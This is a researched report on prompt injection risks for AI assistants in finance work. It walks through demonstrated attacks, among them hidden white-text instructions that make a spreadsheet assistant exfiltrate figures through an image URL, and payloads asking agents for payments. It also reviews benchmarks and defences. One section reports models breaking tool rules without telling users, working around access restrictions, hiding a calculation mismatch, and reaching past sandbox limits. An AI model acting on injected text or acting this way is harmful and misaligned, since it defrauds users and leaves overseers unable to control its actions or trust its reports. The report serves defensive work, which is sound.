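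Phishing usually arrives by email or text, where customers have some reason to be suspicious. This message came from the bank's own assistant inside the bank's app. It could also mention real transactions, which an outside fraudster would not normally know about.

Bunq already had filters against prompt injection. Blue41 shows that a crude attempt is easy to detect, but its successful attempt used a transaction description that avoided the familiar phrases and resembled ordinary transaction data. The description looked harmless on its own and became dangerous only when the assistant combined it with the customer's question and account details.

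Blue41 and Bunq discussed several remedies, including giving the model fewer transaction fields, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links in replies and watching for unusual answers. They then confirmed that the measures Bunq adopted had fixed the vulnerability.

This controlled demonstration shows that one small payment could make the assistant deliver a phishing message to customers, but it doesn't show how many of them would have believed it.

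The test also suggests that an assistant with few privileges can cause harm by misleading its user. The attack on Bunq's assistant needed only its ability to read transactions and answer questions, because the customer would have taken the remaining steps. An accounts payable assistant could do similar harm by telling a clerk that someone had already verified a supplier's new bank account. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint says the impact grows with the AI's privileges, and calls a browser assistant that can only summarise "low-risk". This is broadly right, but only about the damage an assistant can do by itself.

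Companies also receive payment references, and an assistant that matches incoming payments to unpaid invoices has to read them. But an attacker who puts instructions in a payment reference has to send the transfer from a bank account that investigators can trace, so a careful criminal would need to use someone else's account.

### The spreadsheet formula at Ramp

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, has an assistant called Sheets AI that edits spreadsheets. *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes an attack in which the assistant sent confidential figures to an outside server. PromptArmor, a company that monitors the risks of AI products, carried out the attack as a demonstration.

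The user in the demonstration had a workbook open with a confidential financial model, a spreadsheet of the company's figures and forecasts. To compare the company's growth with its industry's, the user imported a table of statistics from an outside source into a separate tab. The table contained instructions in white text on a white background. The user then asked the assistant to compare the two sets of figures.

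The assistant followed the hidden instructions. It collected confidential figures from the financial model and wrote a formula to display an image from the attacker's server, with the figures added to the end of the image's web address. When the spreadsheet tried to load the image, it sent the whole address to the server, which recorded the figures in its log. Sheets AI could edit cells without asking for approval, so the user had no chance to stop it.

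A company reviewing this product could easily have missed the risk, because the assistant only had to insert a formula and needed no tool for sending email or uploading files. The example company's permission table bars its mailbox assistant from sending mail, but the company would also have to check whether any of its assistants can write something that another program will open or load.

PromptArmor reported the problem to Ramp on 19 February 2026 and followed up twice before Ramp confirmed receipt on 14 March. Ramp said the report had arrived while it was switching disclosure programmes. Ramp fixed the problem on 16 March, 25 days after the first report. PromptArmor had found a nearly identical risk in Claude for Excel, so the weakness was not unique to Ramp.

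As with Bunq, this was a demonstration, not a theft by criminals. PromptArmor showed that the figures could be sent out without the user's approval. The attack also required a user to import the attacker's file into a workbook that contained something worth stealing, which is harder to arrange than sending an email.

### Ordinary invoice fraud needs no instruction

Suppose the example company receives a fraudulent invoice that appears to come from its regular cleaning firm but lists a different bank account. The assistant reads and reports the account number correctly, and if the company lets it use that number, the money goes to the fraudster. A filter for injected instructions wouldn't catch this, and a model that never follows such instructions would still make the payment, because the invoice contains no instructions for the assistant.

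This kind of fraud worked on people long before companies had assistants. OnlyCFO's *How I’d Use AI to Commit Fraud*, from a newsletter for finance chiefs, describes an accounts payable team that nearly fell for it. Someone who appeared to be from a supplier's bookkeeping firm wrote that the supplier's bank details had changed. The sender attached a bank letter, forwarded emails in which the supplier seemed to approve the change, and copied in two people who supposedly worked there. The sender also gave a phone number for one of them, in case the team wanted to verify the change. An assistant asked to summarise these emails could have accurately reported that they included an approval in the supplier's name.

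An injected instruction can do more than a false account number because it can involve any record or tool the assistant has access to, including other suppliers' details and employees' travel plans. A false number on the cleaning firm's invoice can divert only payments meant for that firm. The instruction can also be invisible to the clerk, whereas a false account number is usually visible and can be checked against the master file.

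The two kinds of attack overlap in a message such as "our bank details have changed, please update your records". A fraudster might write this to deceive a clerk or to steer an assistant, and an honest supplier might write it after changing banks. Neither a person nor a filter can distinguish these cases by the wording alone. The company therefore needs a rule that no message from a supplier can authorise a change to that supplier's bank details, whether a person or an assistant reads it.

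PowerDMARC calls injection "functionally identical" to business email compromise, the fraud in which a criminal impersonates a supplier or executive by email. The comparison works well for bank account changes, because the same out-of-band check stops both. An employee confirms the change through a channel that the original message does not control, such as by calling a number the company already had on file. The comparison fails for an attack like the one on Ramp's assistant, where the attacker takes data and there is no new bank account to confirm.

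Ordinary fraud is also far more common than injection, as far as anyone can measure. Eftsure cites a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals in which 76% of US organisations reported attempted or actual payments fraud in 2025. Business email compromise affected 74%. A finance department that bought protection against injection but neglected its checks on bank details would still be exposed to the more common problem.

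### Injected text on live websites

Most evidence of prompt injection outside laboratories comes from public websites, because researchers can search them. In April 2026, Google published a study of Common Crawl, an archive that takes a monthly snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages. The researchers searched the archive for phrases typical of prompt injection. Most of the matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection, so the researchers used Google's Gemini model to judge whether each suspicious passage was out of place, then checked the results by hand.

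Google mainly found pranks, attempts to keep AI systems away from a site, guidance for AI summaries, and attempts by businesses to get assistants to promote them. The few attempts to steal data looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced techniques that security researchers published in 2025. But detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from a very small base.

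The study provides little evidence about invoices or email, because Common Crawl omits pages behind a login and most social media, and nobody outside a company can scan its mailbox. Searching for typical phrases would also miss text like Blue41's, which avoided them to get past Bunq's filters. Google's results therefore show that crude injections are common on the open web, but not how many careful ones exist elsewhere.

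Unit 42 classified 6.2% of the injections in its data as attempts at unauthorised transactions, and 28.6% as attempts only to make the AI produce irrelevant output. The attempted transactions included subscribing to a paid plan, making a donation, buying running shoes and sending $5,000 through PayPal. A seller of dubious "military" glasses made 24 attempts on one page to get AI advertisement checkers to approve its advert. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an advertisement checker in real use, but a fraudulent supplier could try the same method against an assistant that reviews invoices.

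In April, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* reported further examples from live websites. According to PowerDMARC, one instructed assistants with payment tools to make a $5,000 PayPal transaction, and Sewani believed its author meant it for immediate use. The amount and payment service match Unit 42's example, so Sewani and Unit 42 may have found the same text.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 report from another security company, shows a similar overlap. Zscaler investigated a website that posed as software documentation. Hidden text told assistants that they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error, and the site offered payment by card or cryptocurrency. Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten collections of code that linked to similar sites. One of those sites is the running-shoe page that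 Unit 42 described in March. When several reports describe the work of the same few people, the problem can look more widespread than it is.

Other sites on Zscaler's list have names that suggest restaurant reservations and travel permits, which an assistant might well look for while arranging a business trip. SC Media reports that the linked sites also asked for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses. Most companies probably wouldn't review a charge of a few dollars individually.

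### Criminal tools and confirmed losses

Criminals have begun to sell software for these attacks. *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026 by the email security vendor Proofpoint, describes advertisements for it on closed criminal forums. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month and include tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions.

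All the samples Proofpoint shows are designed to steal data. One is a PDF confidentiality agreement that looks normal to a person but contains instructions for an assistant to send every spreadsheet it can find to an outside address. Proofpoint is not sure an assistant would process the part of the file that holds these instructions. Another is a meeting invitation whose agenda contains instructions to upload data and then delete the evidence. The invitation appears in the recipient's calendar before they accept it, so an assistant could read it while preparing a summary of the day.

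An advertisement shows that someone expects buyers, but it doesn't show that the product works. Proofpoint had not yet seen criminals use injection regularly or on a large scale. It suspects they have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. The survey figures on payments fraud are consistent with that explanation.

None of these reports identifies a company that lost money because its assistant followed injected text. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, includes an AI-generated summary saying that the campaigns Zscaler found resulted in financial losses, but Zscaler's own report doesn't establish this. In Zscaler's tests, 4 of 26 models made the $3 payment, but the tests ran in an isolated environment with no real money. The cryptocurrency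 wallet on the site had received payments, but for larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler thinks the attacker may have used it in earlier schemes. The site also displayed its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the right amount could have come from a person.

The absence of a confirmed loss is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. A company that discovers a changed bank account will probably record the case as invoice fraud, since the result looks the same. Investigators would need a log of the assistant's tool calls and a copy of everything it had read to find out whether it made the change and which text prompted it. The NSA found that many MCP connectors keep no such log.

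## How often do current models follow injected instructions?

In tests from 2026, recent models followed injected instructions in 0% to more than 30% of attempts. The range reflects differences between the models and between the tests, which varied in the tools the model had, the attacker's skill and the safeguards around the model. A buyer can't interpret a single percentage in a product brochure without those details.

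### How researchers measure resistance

Each test combines a user task with an attacker's goal. For the example company, the task might be to draft a payment for an invoice, while the attacker wants to change the bank account in the supplier's record. Researchers put the attacker's instructions into the invoice, let the assistant work, and then check whether the record changed. The attack success rate is the percentage of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

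Researchers can calculate the attack success rate per attempt or per scenario. Suppose they try 100 attacks in each of ten scenarios, and five attacks succeed, all in the same scenario. The success rate is 0.5% per attempt (5 of 1,000) but 10% per scenario (1 of 10). A vendor could truthfully advertise the first number and leave out the second. Developers also differ on which attempts to count. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic counted only the attacks that the model encountered while it worked.

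Researchers also measure task success under attack, the percentage of user tasks that the assistant completes while malicious text is present, because an assistant that refuses to open invoices will never follow instructions hidden in them but is useless to accounts payable. Buyers need both this number and the rate at which the assistant follows injected instructions, since it can draft the correct payment and still change the bank account for an attacker in the same session.

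Wang and colleagues tested eight defences, and none combined strong, explainable security with usefulness and speed. Defences that restricted the assistant's actions could cost up to three times as much to run, or refused so early that the assistant couldn't finish complex tasks. Text-only filters were cheap to run, but sophisticated attacks got past them.

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), includes simulated banking and travel work similar to some of the work the example company's assistant does. Newer benchmarks have extended the method, including AgentPI by Wang and colleagues, which has five kinds of task in which the assistant has to decide what to do from what it reads. Scores on older benchmarks have also stopped being informative. Anthropic says its Claude models have reached the top of most public benchmarks, and that it has retired one, Agent Red Teaming,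 because the results no longer distinguished between models.

### Results against known attacks

Anthropic now uses the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government AI institutes and several model developers. The benchmark consists of 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because they worked across several models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the competition in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* Participants attacked leading models in 28 new scenarios that involved coding, calling tools and operating a computer through its screen. They tried to cause harm that is hard to undo, including unintended payments and leaks of private data.

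Anthropic published results in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a model it released in July 2026. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
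| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

With one attempt, the attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, so one attempt against Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 against Opus 5.

Anthropic has an interest in a table that puts its own model first, although outside organisations helped to build the benchmark. Anthropic tested the Claude models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include such safeguards. If this difference favours anyone, it should be Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic doesn't treat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as comparable, because participants in the competition had attacked that model directly.

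The less capable models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family did much worse than Sol. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 is also less resistant than Anthropic's larger models on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when it operates a computer through the screen. This matters in accounts payable, where a company that processes thousands of invoices has good reason to choose a cheap, fast model. The company should ask its vendor which model reads the invoices, since the advertised model may handle only the harder questions.

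Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported. Anthropic also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances, and that it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Better resistance to hidden text from a supplier therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will be better at refusing a dishonest employee.

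Developers' results are hard to compare because they publish different information. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection in a single section, on known attacks against connectors. OpenAI reported the result as a robustness score, where higher is better. Readers can't convert that score into the per-attempt and per-scenario rates that Anthropic publishes.

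### Attackers who adapt

A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks tends to overstate safety because developers can train the model to resist those attacks and add filters for their typical wording. A real attacker who fails can rewrite the text and try again. Blue41's test at Bunq showed that careful wording can get past filters.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) shows stronger adaptive attacks bypassing defences against prompt injection. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts the attack to the particular defence. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they collected used automated search to find wording that works, but researchers still tested defences mainly against attacks that people had written from templates.

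Anthropic's card for Opus 5 includes several tests with adaptive attackers. For coding tasks, Anthropic used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that combines automated search, machine learning and human ideas to improve its attacks. Shade first refined its attacks on earlier models, then made 200 attempts against each new model in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 scenarios. Anthropic then added probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. The probes reduced the success rate to 0.18% and the number of scenarios with a successful attack to 4.

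Probes helped Mythos 5 much less. The attack success rate per attempt fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from 8 to 11. The rise may be due to chance, but a company shouldn't assume that a safeguard that works well with one model will work as well with another.

To test browser use, Anthropic had professional attackers write injections for 129 simulated environments and made 10 attempts in each. The next table shows results for models that reasoned at length before acting. Auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, combines probes with a second program that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

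| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Environments with a success, no safeguards | Environments with a success, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |

Mythos 5 had the second-best score on the Gray Swan benchmark, but attackers got it to follow injected instructions in more than half of the browser environments. Sonnet 5 ranked lower on the benchmark but was the most resistant model in the browser environments. A good score in one setting is therefore weak evidence of resistance in another, so an assistant that books hotels through a browser needs to be tested in a browser.

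The auto mode results are impressive, but they don't rule out a small failure rate. If attacks could succeed in 2% of environments like these, a sample of 129 would still show no successful attacks about 7% of the time. The safeguards are also part of Anthropic's own products, so a software company that builds an expense assistant on the same model may not have them.

A perfect score also doesn't guarantee that later results will be as good. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. In Anthropic's July results, the newer Opus 4.8 failed on 7% of coding attempts with extended reasoning and 17% without it. The attacker may have improved between the two tests, or the newer model may have been weaker.

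Other results have improved quickly. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 11 of 14 scenarios (78.6%), and in 8 of 14 (57.1%) with safeguards on. In July, Opus 5 failed in one of 14, although Anthropic may have changed the test in the meantime.

Adaptive tests can exaggerate the danger from an ordinary criminal. Anthropic points out that the attackers in its tests could optimise directly against the scenario and try many times, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how a company has set up its assistant and risks detection with each attempt. A former employee, or another customer of the same accounting software, would know more about the setup.

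### What repeated attempts do to a small percentage

Even a 1% success rate can be a substantial risk for a company that receives many malicious documents. If 100 documents each have a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and in tests, repeated attacks succeed less often than independent attempts would. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for an older model, against which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. (The 63% matches the figure in the previous paragraph by coincidence.) GPT-5.6 Sol shows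 the same pattern. Attacks on it succeeded 3.1% of the time on one attempt and 20% within 15, compared with about 38% within 15 if the attempts were independent.

An average success rate conceals differences between scenarios. In the test where Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15. All of them were in one of the 14 scenarios, where about one attempt in 13 succeeded. None of the 2,600 attempts in the other scenarios did. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success.

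A 1% success rate could mean that every malicious invoice has a 1% chance of working, or that one invoice in 100 works every time. The second case is better for a company that receives a random assortment of weak attacks, but much worse if an attacker finds the invoice that works, because they can then send it to every company that uses the same assistant.

Attempts also affect one another because attackers and defenders learn from them. An attacker can use the assistant's reply to improve the next message, which raises the chance of later success. A defender who notices a strange invoice can block the sender. The simple calculation ignores both effects. It still shows why 1% shouldn't be treated as negligible, but it can't forecast how many attacks will succeed at a particular company.

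### When nobody is attacking

An assistant can also exceed its authority when none of the text it reads is malicious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases from the company's own testing and work. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and it worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effect, and it briefed the White House because some of them involved government websites.

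These models treated a restriction as an obstacle to finishing their task. In one example from the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic had told the model not to use a particular command to fetch web pages. When the permitted tool failed, the model considered the rule, justified breaking it, and used the command without telling the user. In a finance department, an assistant that can't get an invoice approved might look for another way to pay the supplier.

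In another case from the card, the model had to calculate a company's net working capital (its short-term assets minus its short-term debts) and pick the result from a list. It got 3,300, which wasn't on the list. It then guessed which answer the examiners wanted and left a figure out of its explanation to hide the mismatch. A manager who approved a payment based on such an explanation would see no sign of a problem.

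Anthropic found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the Opus 5 outputs it monitored internally. Misleading explanations as serious as the accounting one were equally rare. These rates are low, but they come from Anthropic's own staff, who do different work from an accounts payable team.

Models have also become better at staying within an isolated computer. In a test that tempted them to break out, Claude Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39% of scenarios, and November's Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Compared with earlier models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

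A filter for injected text can't stop a model that exceeds its authority without any injected instruction. Limits on the assistant's permissions work against both injection and this kind of overreach.

### What nobody has measured

None of these tests ran on a live accounts payable or travel booking system. The closest was Zscaler's payment test, which used a website instead of invoices. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on financial AI, found that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks instead of under real financial operating conditions. Financial data and systems are usually private, so it is hard for outsiders to reproduce results.

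Tests also focus on actions that are plainly wrong, such as a payment nobody requested. A false amount in a payment the clerk requested is harder to score, because the assistant has used the right tool and researchers need to know the correct value. A busy clerk is also likely to miss this kind of error.

The number of malicious documents that companies receive is also unknown. An attack success rate is the chance that an attempt works, so to estimate its expected loss, a company would also need to know how many attempts to expect and how much each success would cost.

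A company can measure part of this itself by copying its invoice process into a test system with invented suppliers and planting harmless instructions in some of the invoices. It should run each invoice many times with the same model, tools and safeguards that its staff use, and record how many planted instructions the assistant follows and how many payments it drafts correctly. It should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. If the assistant follows a planted instruction even once, the company can use that invoice to test every later fix.

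## Can the system be built so that a deceived assistant does little harm?

Even the most resistant models sometimes follow injected instructions, so a company that processes thousands of invoices should plan for an attack that gets through. System designers can limit what the attacker gains, for example by ensuring that nothing in an invoice can influence which bank account receives the money. Since 2025, researchers have built several systems on this principle and tested how many attacks they stop and how much ordinary work they prevent.

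### Why filters and checking models give no guarantee

The usual first defence is to try to keep malicious text from influencing the model. A filter removes or rewrites suspicious passages before they reach the model. Developers can also put markers around outside text, or repeat the employee's request after it so that the request carries more weight. Some systems use a second model to check the incoming text or the assistant's proposed tool call for signs of an attack.

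Anthropic's browser tests showed that these measures reduce attacks, but each one depends on judging text that the attacker wrote and can rewrite. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns especially against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

David C rejects the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection for a related reason. Developers could fix SQL injection because databases already treat commands and data differently. Language models lack that distinction, and filters, markers and special training are attempts to add it. Developers who accept the comparison may expect a complete fix and put off limiting what the assistant can do. He wants them to treat prompt injection as a permanent risk, and says a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

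*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) indicates how large that remaining risk can be. It cites figures from Nasr and colleagues showing that attack success against defences that work inside the model's text rose from a reported rate near zero to more than 90% once attackers adapted. The paper also tested one defence that restricts actions from outside the model, and attacks on it succeeded 4.2% of the time before adaptation and 2.6% after. The result for this defence is only suggestive, because it comes from a sample of three in preliminary work that has not been peer-reviewed.

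An attacker can write text that deceives both the assistant and a second model that checks it. A checker that sees only the proposed tool call is harder to reach with such text, but the attacker may still control the values in that call. Willison (2026), a programmer who collects cases of data theft through AI assistants on his weblog, calls stopping 99% of attacks "a failing grade" in security because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

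Filters are still useful because they stop crude attacks with little effort and give early warning. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so a company that logs failed tool calls may notice an attack before it succeeds. He advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

### Keeping private data, outside text and outward actions apart

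Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an assistant that can access private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. The attack on Ramp's spreadsheet assistant needed all three, so removing any one would have prevented the theft. Willison thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove.

The trifecta describes data theft, but a false payment can harm a company without any data leaving it. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, covers both. Under the rule, an assistant should have no more than two of three properties in one session unless a person supervises it or some other reliable check validates its actions. The properties are processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change records or communicate externally.

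Under this rule, the example company's assistant could read hotel descriptions alongside an employee's travel history, as long as it only recommended a hotel. Paying an invoice involves all three properties, because the assistant reads a supplier's text, uses the accounting system and creates a payment. The company can split the work into separate sessions with narrower permissions, but the second session still needs an invoice number and an amount from the first.

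David C recommends a simpler rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Anyone can email the example company's invoice mailbox, so an assistant that has just read an email there should have only the powers the company would give a stranger.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested a strict rule of this kind at Microsoft. Their system marked the whole conversation as untrusted as soon as outside text entered it, and then refused any tool call with serious consequences. This stopped every real attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking and travel work. But the assistant completed fewer than half as many banking tasks as it did without the rule, even with no attacker present. Travel task completion hardly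 fell, because the policy let many travel tools run after the assistant had read outside text, as long as no private data leaked. Banking is the closest of these tasks to accounts payable, so the rule could also prevent the assistant from completing much of that work.

### Planning before reading

An assistant can also commit to a plan before it reads anything from outside. Suppose a clerk asks it to draft a payment for the cleaning firm's latest invoice. The assistant can plan from that request alone to read the invoice, look up the firm, find the purchase order and draft the payment. If the invoice contains an instruction to edit the supplier's record, the instruction has no effect, because the plan doesn't include that step and the system won't add it.

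In a weaker version, the model chooses in advance only which tools it will use. Costa and colleagues found that this reduced the number of successful attacks on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, from 152 to 20. A fixed list can't stop an attack that uses only tools the task also needs. For example, an attacker who wants a larger payment can get the assistant to enter the wrong amount in "draft payment", a tool it needs for the real payment.

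Some tasks, such as "deal with whatever the supplier is asking for", can't be planned this way because the right steps depend on what the assistant reads. Costa and colleagues put 7 of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks in this group, but only 5% of its office tasks. A plan can include alternatives, such as drafting a payment if the amounts match and alerting the clerk if they don't. The supplier's text can then influence which alternative the system follows, but it can't add a new one.

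The attacker also must not be able to change the plan while the assistant works. Willison proposed using two models for this in 2023. The planning model receives the employee's request and can call tools, but it never receives the invoice. A separate reading model, which has no tools, processes the invoice. When the reading model extracts the amount, the system stores it under a name, and the planning model uses that name in later steps without seeing the amount.

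FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, relaxes this restriction when the plan depends on the content. The reading model can send the planning model a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a short list, such as whether a document is an invoice or a credit note. An attacker might falsify the answer but can't fit an instruction into it.

Separating the models isn't enough if the planning model can still access the hidden text. FIDES allows this, and 21 attacks succeeded with its other checks turned off. A stricter version that never revealed the text had no real attack successes, but it completed only 57% of the banking tasks, compared with 99% for an ordinary assistant.

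### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, adds a record of where every value came from. The planning model writes its plan as a short computer program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program one step at a time and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the company's rules and refuses the call if it breaks one. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what this check can block.

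FIDES works similarly, with one label for whether a value is trustworthy and another for who may see it. When the system combines two values, the result gets the stricter label of each kind, so a total calculated from a trusted price and an untrusted quantity is untrusted. A record looked up with an untrusted value is also untrusted. With its checks on, FIDES let through none of the 152 attacks that had worked on the unprotected assistant, according to the researchers' own review of the results.

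*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL on five models, using a modified version of AgentDojo in which one assistant delegates work to several others. Each model faced 949 attacks in each configuration. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but the paper warns that stronger, adaptive attacks might.

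They also ran CaMeL without any rules about where values come from. Their figures therefore show the benefit of protecting the plan, but not whether CaMeL would stop a false bank account or amount.

### One forged invoice, step by step

Suppose a criminal sends the example company an invoice that appears to come from its regular cleaning firm. The company owes the firm €4,800, but the invoice is for €8,400 and lists the criminal's bank account. The invoice also contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to replace the account in the firm's supplier record with the criminal's.

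A clerk selects the firm from the accounting system's own list and asks for a draft payment. The planning model writes a program that reads the invoice, looks up the firm in the supplier master file, retrieves its open purchase order and drafts the payment. The reading model then extracts the details from the invoice. The interpreter now has these values:

| Value | Where it came from | May the draft payment use it? |
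|---|---|---|
| Supplier number | The clerk's selection | Yes |
| Invoice number | The invoice | Yes, as a reference only |
| Criminal's bank account | The invoice | No |
| Firm's bank account | The master file, using the clerk's supplier number | Yes |
| €8,400 | The invoice | Only if it matches the purchase order |
| €4,800 | The purchase order | For comparison only |

Even if the reading model follows the hidden instruction, it can't change the supplier's record, because it has no tool for editing suppliers and the plan doesn't include an edit. The false account fails because a rule allows "draft payment" to run only with an account from the supplier master file. The interpreter would refuse the call even if the planning model had written a program that used the account on the invoice. If the supplier really has changed banks, the payment goes to its old account until someone confirms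 the change through an out-of-band check.

A false amount is harder to stop. Protecting the plan makes no difference, because the plan is what the clerk wanted and the assistant uses the right tools in the right order. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a rule that blocks a transfer if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. This rule would stop the €8,400 payment, but it would also block payment of every genuine invoice, because the amount due always comes from the supplier. If the company removes the condition on amounts, the false amount passes.

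The company therefore needs a rule that compares the amount with the purchase order and the record of receipt, the three-way match accounts payable already uses. Here the match fails and the clerk gets an alert. If a bill has no purchase order, as may happen with legal advice, the system has no trusted amount to compare, so a spending limit or a person has to catch the error.

When invoices are processed overnight, no clerk is there to select the supplier. If the assistant takes the supplier number from the invoice instead, FIDES would mark the bank account the assistant looks up with it as untrusted, even though the account is in the master file. The company could make an exception when the supplier number exactly matches an approved supplier with an open order for the same amount. An attacker could then cause a payment too early or for the wrong order, but the money would go to a real supplier's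 account.

The company can get much of this protection more simply by giving the assistant a payment tool with no bank account field. Tracking is more useful for broader tools, such as Microsoft's newer Dynamics connector, or when the company wants one rule to cover many tools.

CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It can reject a program that would pay an account from an invoice, then identify the step that broke the rule so the planning model can revise the plan. It can also check the order of steps, such as whether an approval comes before a payment. In a test that simulated a security team, it caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express. In a related test, the user himself asked to skip an approval because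 time was short, and CaMeLoT rejected the plan. It can't compare the two amounts on the forged invoice, because nobody knows them until the tools have run.

### When labels are lost or wrong

A label can disappear when one assistant passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three assistants, each protected by CaMeL. The first retrieved information about job applicants from a database that contained an injected instruction. The second summarized this information in a written request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

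The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and keeping the labels attached to the data, after which no attack in their benchmark succeeded. The example company could make the same mistake if its mailbox assistant wrote "please pay this invoice" followed by a summary, and its payment assistant read both as a request. The mailbox assistant should instead send the invoice details as separate, labelled fields.

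Storing a value can have the same effect. If someone changes a supplier's account number in the master file because of a fraudulent email, the false number later looks as trustworthy as any other. The rule in the worked example is therefore only as good as the company's control over who can edit that file.

A model can also obscure where information came from. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that assistants routinely paraphrase, summarise and translate text, so a search for copied words won't find everything an attacker influenced. Text can also affect the choice of a later action without appearing in it. CaMeL avoids much of this by treating everything from the reading model as untrusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that in its interpreter, a value can still keep its trusted label when an untrusted condition determined it, for example when a program selects one of two approved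 accounts depending on what an invoice says.

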